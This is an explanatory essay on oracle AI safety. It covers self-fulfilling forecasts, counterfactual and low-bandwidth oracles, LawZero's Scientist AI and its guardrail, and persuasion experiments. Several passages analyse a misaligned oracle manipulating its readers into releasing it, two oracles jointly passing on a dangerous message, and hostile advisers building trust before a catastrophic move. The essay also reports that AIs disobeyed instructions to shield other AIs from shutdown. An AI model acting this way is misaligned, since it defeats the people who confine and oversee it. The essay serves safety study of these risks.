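Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it gets the best score after people have reacted, and performatively stable if retraining on the outcomes it produced wouldn't change it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. In the newspaper example, "100%" is optimal, while "10%", "60%" and "90%" are stable. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market comes close to a self-consistent forecast if no single trader can move the price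 much.

Retraining removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but a run may still follow. If the newspaper's AI first forecasts a 50% chance of a run, the real chance becomes 47.6%. The next version forecasts 47.6%, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the real chance becomes 71.8%, and the forecasts gradually rise to 90%. The first forecast determines how likely a run becomes, and nobody chose that forecast with the bank's customers in mind.

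Training the system only on events from before it existed avoids this feedback, because its forecasts can't have affected them. But when people start using the system, it may fail to account for its own influence and forecast 6 when the company will earn 7.8.

Boeken and colleagues offer a way to keep scoring published forecasts without rewarding predictability. Only $(p-f(p))^2$ measures whether a forecast was honest, so they estimate that term and leave out the rest. This requires several outcomes of the same kind after the same forecast. If the oracle gives a forecast of $p$ for each of $n$ similar banks and a share $\hat p$ of them fail, its penalty is

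$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The subtracted part corrects for luck in a small sample. On average, the penalty is zero for every honest forecast, so the oracle would do equally well with "5%" and "99%". It therefore has no reason to cause failures or to prevent them. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes, so it can't score a forecast about a single election. It also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but one bank's failure can start a panic at others.

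### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke take a more direct approach by ensuring that the oracle never gets a reward for an answer that anyone reads. They call their design the counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random draw then determines whether there is an "erasure", which has a small fixed probability, such as 1%.
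3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the actual result, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

To see which answer this rewards, let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the answer and $E$ the erasure. Using minus the squared error as the score, the oracle's expected reward is

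$$P(E)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\right]$$

$$= -P(E)\left[(o - \mathbb{E}[F\mid E])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)\right]$$

The oracle can't affect $P(E)$, which the random draw fixes. An ordinary oracle could lower the variance by making the world more predictable, but this one can't, because the variance term covers only cases where nobody sees the answer. Its answer affects only the squared gap, so it maximizes its expected reward by answering $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

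Everitt and colleagues describe the same design as a coin toss between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode, the answer can influence the world, but the reward is always zero. The reward depends on what happens only in reward mode, when the answer can't influence the outcome. The oracle therefore can't earn a reward by influencing the world.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network to predict each company's profit, and it learned only from the erasures. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit followed the rule with 0.7 and 0.6.

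The network's error fell to zero on the erased answers but not on the answers that people read, so it learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast. A perfectly trained network would forecast 25 for the most profitable company, which would then earn 32.5 if the forecast were published. Over all 26 companies, its mean squared error on published forecasts would be about 19, or a typical error of more than 4. The experiment is a weak test of safety, because a network with one hidden layer and one number to report couldn't have manipulated anyone.

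### What the counterfactual oracle costs

The design forecasts what would happen if people didn't receive the forecast. An investor who reads "6" will be wrong by 1.8. She could correct the forecast if she knew how the market would react, but predicting that reaction may be the hardest part of the question.

This limitation can be an advantage for warnings. Health officials deciding whether to act on an outbreak forecast want to know what would happen if the forecast didn't prompt them to act. The counterfactual oracle predicts roughly that, and its forecast doesn't become useless when they prevent the outbreak. A counterfactual forecast exists even in the Covid-19 case, where no published forecast can be correct.

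The world without an answer can become unusual, though. If traders consult an oracle every morning, they will notice when there is no forecast, and some may panic. The oracle would then correctly describe a market disturbed by the missing forecast, which isn't the market people wanted to know about.

Automatic scoring limits which questions the oracle can be asked. The scoring system must be able to determine the right answer by itself, from a source chosen in advance that the oracle can't manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The same is true of any conditional forecast or plan. To ask what would happen if it raised the levee, the city must be willing to raise it after an erasure, without having seen the answer.

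Erasures are also the oracle's only source of feedback. If 1% of answers are erased, developers get on average one training example per hundred questions, and they wait a year for it if the questions are about next year. Erasing more answers speeds up learning, but people lose more of the answers they asked for.

People may be tempted to ask another oracle after an erasure, which would undermine the design. Suppose everyone knows that if the first oracle's answer about the company is erased, investors will read a second oracle's answer instead. If the second oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8. The first oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is 7.8, which is no longer a prediction of what the company would earn without a forecast.

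If investors ask another copy after every erasure, each copy does best by predicting the effect of the next copy's answer. The copies can all be right only if they forecast 10.5, the self-consistent value. With the bank, they could all be right by saying "5%" or by saying "99%", and "99%" would score better. So people have to accept that some questions will go unanswered, which would be hard for a government in a crisis.

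(Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. They advise asking it questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it.)

### Asking about each possible answer

People can also ask the oracle how its forecasts would affect the outcome. For example, they could ask how likely a bank run would be if the oracle published a forecast of 10%, then 20%, and so on. The answers would give the first two columns of the newspaper's table. People could then decide which forecast to publish, or whether to publish one at all.

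Each of these questions has a single correct answer, even when the original question has three or none. The oracle also doesn't choose which forecast to publish, so it can't pick the one that would make the outcome easiest to predict.

LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, has adopted this approach for its planned Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no preferences about outcomes. In this design, ordinary program code searches the answers for a self-consistent forecast. If it finds several, Bengio and colleagues want it to choose among them by explicit criteria that people have checked, including safety. If it finds none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the Covid-19 example, even the best available forecast, 50%, would be wrong by 50 points, so it would be better to publish nothing.

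*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests that the forecast could instead be chosen without considering its consequences, for example by selecting the one that "commits the least about the future". For the bank with two self-consistent forecasts, this gives 5%, because 99% is closer to certainty. But for the newspaper it gives 60%, the forecast closest to even odds, even though an equally honest forecast of 10% would have made a run much less likely. Ignoring consequences prevents hidden steering, but it can lead to a much worse result than openly considering them.

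The approach depends on accurate answers about unpublished forecasts, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting them "remains an open problem". As with other conditional forecasts, nobody can observe what would have happened if these had been published, and it would be irresponsible for a newspaper to announce a 90% chance of a bank run just to find out. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is unknown whether a system could learn from toy cases how the public would react to a real oracle.

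Boeken and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if people took particular actions, instead of what would happen if a particular forecast were published. A forecast of an outbreak affects infections only through what people do about it. If the government asks for one forecast with social distancing and another without, both can be correct, whatever it decides after reading them. Climate scientists already do this when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people react, such forecasts are guaranteed to be correct only if they specify every action through which they could affect the result. For example, if the forecasts frighten many citizens into staying at home, the one "without distancing" will be wrong.

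These forecasts still need a scoring rule, and the oracle can again gain by misreporting its forecasts for options that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't fix this in general. They offer a partial solution for cases where the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. It bases most of the oracle's reward on how good the result is, and adds a small accuracy bonus to encourage honesty about the chosen option. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, or the oracle could gain by recommending a worse but more predictable one. Like the scheme that gives advisers shares in a project, this would train an AI to be an agent.

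When several honest forecasts are available, somebody has to choose which one to publish. A banking regulator with the newspaper's table could publish the 10% forecast and probably prevent a run, while a speculator who had bet against the bank could use the same table to start one. If depositors learned that the regulator always publishes the calmest forecast it can defend, they might stop believing its forecasts, and the table would no longer describe how they react.

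## Can a system that only answers questions do serious harm?

An oracle with goals of its own might mislead the people who act on its answers. Even without such goals, it might give them a plan that looks much better than it is, or give accurate answers to someone who wants to hurt others.

### An oracle with goals of its own

The argument that a misaligned oracle would manipulate its readers rests on the oracle's incentives and doesn't require malice. *Thinking inside the box* warned in 2012 that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals. Armstrong and O'Rorke later reduced the problem to a simple model in which an oracle receives a question and chooses one message to send. Most messages bring an ordinary reward. The model assumes that at least one message would eventually lead people to release the oracle from its restrictions, which would bring the highest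 possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward, and is clever enough to find that message, will send it.

An oracle can gain from sending a manipulative message even if the message will probably fail. Suppose the oracle gets a reward of 1 for an honest answer, 100 for being released and 0 for a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, manipulation has the higher expected reward whenever $100q > 1$, so a 2% chance is enough. If developers penalize a failed attempt by 50, the chance must be above 34%. If the reward for release is no greater than the reward for an honest answer, manipulation never has the higher expected reward. The counterfactual oracle design relies on this, because it gives no reward for any answer that people read.

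The argument fails if the oracle has no goals for what happens after it answers, as LawZero intends for its Scientist AI. It also fails if no message the oracle can send would persuade people to advance its goals.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, describes an informal test of how easily people can be persuaded to release a confined AI. Yudkowsky played the AI, and volunteers played gatekeepers who would get $10 if they kept him confined. He persuaded three out of five to let him out. Trained staff with more at stake might well have refused, but a superintelligent oracle would also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

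### How persuasive are today's AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement about British policy. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

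| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

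The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

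In another experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is rough because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

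These experiments show that an AI instructed to persuade can do so better than experts, at least by text and with paid volunteers who don't know the persuader. An oracle that writes long answers would have the same advantage in volume. But moving someone's opinion on a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting a wary official to do something drastic. The developers also hadn't trained these AIs to have secret aims, so the results measure ability, not what an oracle would choose to do.

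An AI that nobody has told to persuade may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person and some decided without a discussion. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, with no statistically significant differences. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to what human advisers suggested. It seems to have adapted its advice to its users instead of pushing its own answer.

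### Can people tell whose side an adviser is on?

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to practise with untrustworthy oracles. A chess player receives advice from an AI far better at chess than either player. A random draw at the start determines whether the advice is meant to help the player win or lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. Researchers would train both kinds of adviser by having AIs play enormous numbers of games, and then let people play with them.

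They would measure, among other things, how likely an adviser has to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. In some games this probability is very low. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. A player who guesses has a 10% chance of finding it, so following an adviser that is only 11% likely to be friendly improves the player's chances. Chess is harder because a hostile adviser can suggest good moves for most of the game and one disastrous move at the right moment.

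A friendly adviser therefore needs to give advice that a hostile one would never give. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player opens two doors, one after the other, and the adviser suggests a door each time. A large prize is behind one door, a small prize is behind another, and nothing is behind the rest. If the first suggestion leads to the large prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never let the player win the large prize just to keep them from the small one.

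Now suppose one of the doors hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second. The large prize is worth 10, and the trap is worth −100. A hostile adviser will lead the player to the prize first so that the player trusts its second suggestion. A friendly adviser can't prove that it is friendly, because a hostile one would copy whatever it did. The same problem affects any oracle that builds a good record on minor questions before people ask it one with catastrophic stakes.

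Volunteers later played two similar games with human advisers. In each, a weak player faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The first player won, though the program made several bad mistakes. Afterwards, he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The second player was almost a beginner. His honest adviser warned him that a capture would be a terrible blunder, but he was short of time, made the capture and lost. He had also misunderstood chess notation and thought there was only one liar. The organiser ran only these two games, which are far too few to show how often people would spot a liar.

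Jones, Wong and colleagues ran larger experiments on a related question in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). People answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Before the last question, the AI had argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the experimenters found no real difference.

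Students in an earlier check got only 47% of these questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so people had little knowledge of their own to judge the advice by. People who consult a superhuman oracle would often be in the same position, and they might wait years to learn whether its answers about the distant future were right. The AI's explanations may not help them either. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

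### The low-bandwidth oracle

If people can't reliably spot a manipulative message, they can try to prevent the oracle from sending one. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth design, people write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle can only choose from that list. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

The oracle's reward must depend on one question at a time. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together get it released.

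People always read these answers, so they also need to avoid questions where naming an answer makes it the right one. Armstrong and O'Rorke's condition is that the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent must still be the best one when the oracle can announce its answer. With $R(o)$ as the reward for answer $o$, this is

$$\arg\max_{o\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o)\mid \text{silence}] = \arg\max_{o\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o)\mid o \text{ announced}]$$

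Suppose investors ask an oracle which company's shares will rise most this week. If the oracle gave no answer, company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 3%. If being named adds one percentage point, naming B raises its gain only to 4%, so A is the only correct answer. If being named adds four points, naming B raises its gain to 7%, ahead of A's 5%. Either answer would then be correct if the oracle gave it, so the oracle can choose between them for reasons other than accuracy.

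Two answers that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Choosing from a list of 32 answers conveys 5 bits, because $2^5 = 32$. Suppose people have checked all 32 and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5, but nobody has checked the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ combinations. If both oracles must wait for the full answer before they get their rewards, each can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to their release. People can avoid this by checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they run the second, but only if half an answer can be checked separately.

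How much usefulness the restriction costs depends on the question. The city choosing whether to put up its $10 million flood barrier needs to know only whether the chance of a flood is above 10%, so a single "yes" or "no" is enough. With 32 evenly spaced answers, an oracle can state any probability to within about 1.6 percentage points, and the rounding worsens its expected Brier score by less than 0.0001 on average. (An embassy worried about rare events would want a list with more small probabilities.)

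Limiting an oracle to five-bit answers makes it far less useful for plans. A page of about 3,000 characters carries roughly 3,000 bits, even after allowing for how predictable English is, so the oracle would need 600 answers to write it. The engineers could still write 32 designs themselves and ask which is best, but they would never get a design they hadn't thought of or an explanation of the choice.

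When people ask an oracle which research project to fund, they again can't see how the rejected ones would have done. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest funding a second project, picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

The persuasion experiments support keeping answers short. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. But the restricted AI that tied with champion debaters still wrote about 55 words at a time, which is far more than 5 bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could still steer human development through its choice of answers.

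### Plans that look better than they are

An oracle with no goals of its own can also return a disastrous plan, if people ask for the plan that will look best to them. Suppose the engineers ask for the flood plan that a review panel would rate highest. Out of every million possible plans, 10,000 are good and would score between 80 and 90 out of 100, one has a terrible flaw that the panel can't see, and the rest are mediocre and would score below 80. The flawed plan would score 100, because it spends its whole budget on the things the panel checks.

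| Plans searched | Chance of finding a good plan | Chance of returning the flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | over 99.99% |

A weak oracle that searches 1,000 plans nearly always helps the engineers, but a much more powerful one that searches ten million nearly always gives them a flawed plan. This happens even though good plans outnumber flawed ones by 10,000 to one, because the oracle returns only the highest-scoring plan.

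AI safety researchers use "siren world" for a future that seems irresistible but hides something terrible, and "marketing world" for one that is chosen because everything in it serves to impress whoever inspects it. A manipulative AI could design either, but a thorough enough search of possible futures would find them even without such an AI.

The example assumes that the plans the panel overrates most score higher than any truly good plan. If the panel's mistakes were small and random, a bigger search would still find better plans, though the panel would usually score the winner somewhat too high. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for plans too complicated for people to understand.

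The engineers could instead accept the first plan that scores above 80. That plan has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the flawed one, however many plans the oracle could have searched. This works only if the plans come up in a random order, so it gives no protection against a misaligned oracle that chooses which acceptable plan to present first. It would be safer for the engineers to write the options themselves and ask the oracle only to forecast what would happen under each, but they would then lose any plans the oracle could have invented.

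Training a model on human ratings also selects for answers that look good, so an oracle might give such answers even when people ask for something else.

### True answers in the wrong hands

An accurate, complete answer that gives the user exactly what they wanted can also do harm. Bostrom calls true information that could cause harm an "information hazard". Miller and colleagues apply the idea to their own proposal, which might include training a hostile adviser to design bridges with catastrophic flaws that are hard to detect. A saboteur could pass those designs to real builders, or an engineer could use one that was mislabelled. A hostile adviser in a biology simulation might produce something much worse. Miller and colleagues suggest erasing some of these results before anybody sees them.

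Making an oracle more accurate or more loyal to its users does nothing to solve this problem, and can make it worse. Limiting it to short answers doesn't reliably help either, since a true "yes" may be all that someone planning an attack needs. An oracle helps such a person a great deal if they lack knowledge, but much less if they lack money or materials.

As with the theorem on public advice, the obvious precaution is to control who can ask, but this gives more power to whoever has access. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this concern about persuasive AI, which they say could strengthen those who can already afford the best systems, or the companies that decide which positions their models will produce arguments for.

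### Is an oracle still safer than the same system free to act?

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that a superintelligent oracle could probably talk its way out of confinement, but argues that oracles are still "strictly safer" than general AIs. A general AI can do everything an oracle can, including send messages, and can also act directly. Taking away an AI's ability to build things removes many ways it could cause harm, and people can add other precautions, such as resetting the system after each answer.

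The paper's other main argument is that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts freely. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want a free-acting AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. The argument is convincing for forecasts, since political opponents can agree on what makes a flood forecast accurate. It is much less convincing for plans and open-ended questions, where someone has to decide which of many true things to mention.

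An oracle is safer than a free-acting system if people use both in the same way, but people may build more oracles because they seem safer. Suppose a free-acting system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and an oracle has a 2% chance. If people build six oracles instead of one free-acting system, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11%. The oracle's advantage is also smaller for misuse, because a person who means harm is willing to act on its answers.

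Much of the remaining advantage comes from the delay between answer and action, which gives people time to think and refuse. The delay is shortest when the answer is a computer program. If someone runs the program without understanding it, the oracle has in effect acted on the world.

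## Can an AI be highly capable and have no goals of its own?

If an oracle had no preferences about what happens after it answers, people wouldn't have to wonder whose interests it favored. Researchers have disagreed for more than fifteen years about whether a very capable system could lack such preferences.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a case for AI without goals in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He suggested that a far more advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action would maximize a stated quantity and then showing the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would also carry out the action.

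In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered by contrasting driving directions with a plan to cure a disease. Drivers agree on what makes a route good, and a route has few other effects that matter. A plan to cure a disease has countless effects, and the system has to decide which few to mention. It also has to search an enormous number of possible plans for the ones that score well. As in his 2008 essay, he argued that finding good answers takes a goal-directed search, which remains even if the system can't act.

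Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform tools. A person who has to approve every suggestion slows the system down, so customers will prefer an AI that acts by itself. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time. If so, an agent would beat a passive tool even at answering questions.

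Events up to 2026 support much of Branwen's case. The leading forecasting systems already choose what to read and delegate parts of the work to several models. Developers also mostly sell agents, as Bengio acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

The same forecasting systems also show that a program can carry out a directed search without preferring an outcome. Cassi's program looks for news about whether OpenAI will list its shares because a programmer told it to, and nothing in its code favours a listing. The language models it calls may have preferences, since developers trained them on human writing and with rewards. A weather model is very capable within its field and has no preference about the weather. The open question is whether a system could be as indifferent as a weather model and still understand people, politics and its own effect on them.

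### Three parts of agency

LawZero's Scientist AI is a proposal for such a system. Fornasiere and colleagues start by dividing agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the tendency to favour some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
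- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

They argue that taking away any one of these greatly reduces the danger, and they want to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. But the parts aren't fully separate, because a more intelligent system can do more with the same affordances, as the persuasion experiments showed for plain text. Most of the safety therefore has to come from the absence of goals.

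Their definition of a goal is broad enough to include a lopsided scoring rule. Suppose developers use the logarithmic score to train a program to estimate flood risk, and the evidence supports an 8% chance. The program scores best by reporting 8%. If the developers double the penalty for assigning a low probability to a flood that happens, it scores best by reporting about 15%. By this definition, the altered program has a slight preference, even though nobody would call it an agent.

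Bengio thinks today's language models acquire unwanted goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who want to survive, and developers then reward them for results or for answers that people like. He told 80,000 Hours that some AIs have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He said this is hard to explain as reward-seeking, but it is what a person might do for others like them. The Scientist AI design is meant to prevent AIs from acquiring goals in either way.

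### From "x" to "this source said x"

LawZero's answer to the problem of imitation is contextualisation, which means rewriting the training data so that it separates facts from claims. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The rewritten data would record that he wrote it, along with details such as the source and date. Bengio and colleagues call these records communication acts. They reserve a separate factual form for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements.

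The system then has to explain why people said what they said, and it must consider the truth of each claim as one possible part of the explanation. Suppose a levee has a 50% chance of being sound. An independent engineer would call it sound 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so her favourable report raises the chance to 82%. A contractor who wants to be paid would call it sound 95% of the time either way, so his report doesn't change the chance, and neither do ten more from contractors like him. A model that had only learned to continue the contractors' text would nearly always write that the levee is sound.

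Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that current models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, no matter how often these appear online. Bengio largely accepted this but said that models still pick up errors and prejudices that most people share.

A harder problem is that nearly all the verified facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, whereas people also want to ask about politics and psychology. Bengio said the verified facts mainly teach the system a way of stating how things are, which people can then use to ask about anything. If the system lacked good evidence in some field, he expected it to give probabilities far from 0% and 100%. That would be a safe way to fail, but in politics, statements in this form might instead come to mean something like "respectable sources agree that". Bengio and colleagues treat the transfer between fields as an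 assumption for developers to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

They also describe contextualisation only as a set of requirements, not as a finished algorithm. According to Bengio, engineers wouldn't need to judge each statement, because they could decide whether a whole database counts as verified, and a small percentage of errors would do little harm.

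### The predictor and the explainer

The central component is a predictor that takes a question and returns a probability. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with an initial belief and updating it on all the evidence according to the rules of probability. For a claim $y$ and background information $x$,

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's answer, $D$ is the contextualised data, and $P_0$ is the prior, or the probabilities before any data. The prior covers a vast range of causal explanations of the world and gives simpler ones higher probability. Nobody can calculate the right-hand side exactly, so training can only bring the predictor's answer closer to it.

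Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the form of the model, and not on the effects those answers would have. Such a predictor can still be badly wrong if the data are poor.

They focus especially on confident errors, such as assigning a claim a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%. They prove that with enough training such errors become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all of those questions, which is most of what a user would want to know.

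A neural network's immediate answer can be unreliable, so an explainer (Fornasiere and colleagues call it a generator) suggests hypotheses that might bear on the question. The predictor then gives each hypothesis a probability and combines the results. Asked whether a levee will fail, the explainer might suggest hidden cracks. If the predictor gives cracks a 20% chance, and failure a 30% chance with cracks and 5% without, the combined answer is

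$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

If the predictor's immediate answer was 4%, the two answers conflict, and training can penalise the conflict before anyone knows whether the levee will fail. The user can also read the hypotheses behind a forecast.

Yudkowsky's point partly holds for this arrangement, because the explainer does search for something. But Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the predictor has to be neutral. A misleading explainer can propose a bad argument, but it can't set the probability of each step. It could still do some damage by omitting the hypothesis that matters, since an imperfect predictor may give a different answer when nobody has mentioned cracks.

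### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance is the requirement that training never reward a predictor for what its answers bring about. It rules out reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and gets a reward for good results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best record. Developers can still train the predictor to predict the effects of an action, including publishing its own forecast, but they score the answer only on how well it fits a fixed set of past data.

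Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier writers assumed developers would train oracles by rewarding accurate forecasts. An oracle trained this way could gain by making the world easier to predict (his extreme example was "kill everyone") or by lying now to get more computing power later. Scoring it only on past data removes both incentives.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, which they illustrate with a marker on a line. At each step the marker moves left or right, and people's reliance on the forecast makes any forecast between 25% and 75% come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the predictor should give. A predictor with a hidden goal of moving the marker to +5 could forecast a 75% chance of a move right whenever the marker was left of +5, and a 25% chance whenever it was right of +5. Each forecast would be correct, and the marker would drift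 to +5.

The definition rules this out by symmetry. Nothing in the prior distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways. If $b(z)$ is how far its forecast of a rightward move exceeds 50% when the marker is at $z$, then

$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A predictor steering towards +5 leans right at both +3 and −3, which breaks the rule. But one steering towards zero satisfies it, because zero is its own mirror image. So the rule blocks only some hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how much protection it would give in realistic cases, where exact symmetries are harder to find. They require the training process to respect the symmetry, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, and they say outsiders would find even this difficult to check.

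Developers may train each new version on data that includes events influenced by its predecessor's answers. Forecasts and events can then still converge, as they did when the newspaper's AI retrained on bank runs. But the predictor doesn't choose which forecasts to publish, because LawZero leaves that to the scaffold.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the same predictor how likely some specified harm would be if it released the answer, and how likely if it didn't. Call these probabilities $h_1$ and $h_0$. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold $\alpha$:

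$$\ln\frac{h_1}{1-h_1} - \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} \ge \alpha$$

This measures roughly how many times larger the risk becomes, when the risk is small. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, an increase of 0.69. But it would release an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. Designers would therefore need stricter thresholds for harms that are already likely.

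The rule also depends on silence being safe, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue in an emergency. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and fifty answers each add 0.09. If the effects add up, a risk of one in 10,000 grows to almost 1%, although every answer passed the check. Designers would have to set a limit for the whole period of use as well as for each answer.

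### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above such an overall limit. Their theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor starts from three claims.

A predictor that correctly rates harmful answers as harmful will trigger its own guardrail. A predictor could therefore cause a harm that takes many steps only by wrongly rating many answers as safe, in a pattern that keeps the harmful plan going. Training starts from a neural network with random settings, and very few such networks make errors in this pattern. Nothing in training makes the pattern more likely, because training ignores the consequences of the network's answers.

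To turn this into a bound, they sort predictors into groups with about the same training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The theorem holds because the dangerous share within every group is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all groups can't be higher. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If $C$ is a trillion instead, the bound is 100%, which is useless. The bound's value therefore depends on how large $C$ and $R$ are, which the theorem doesn't determine.

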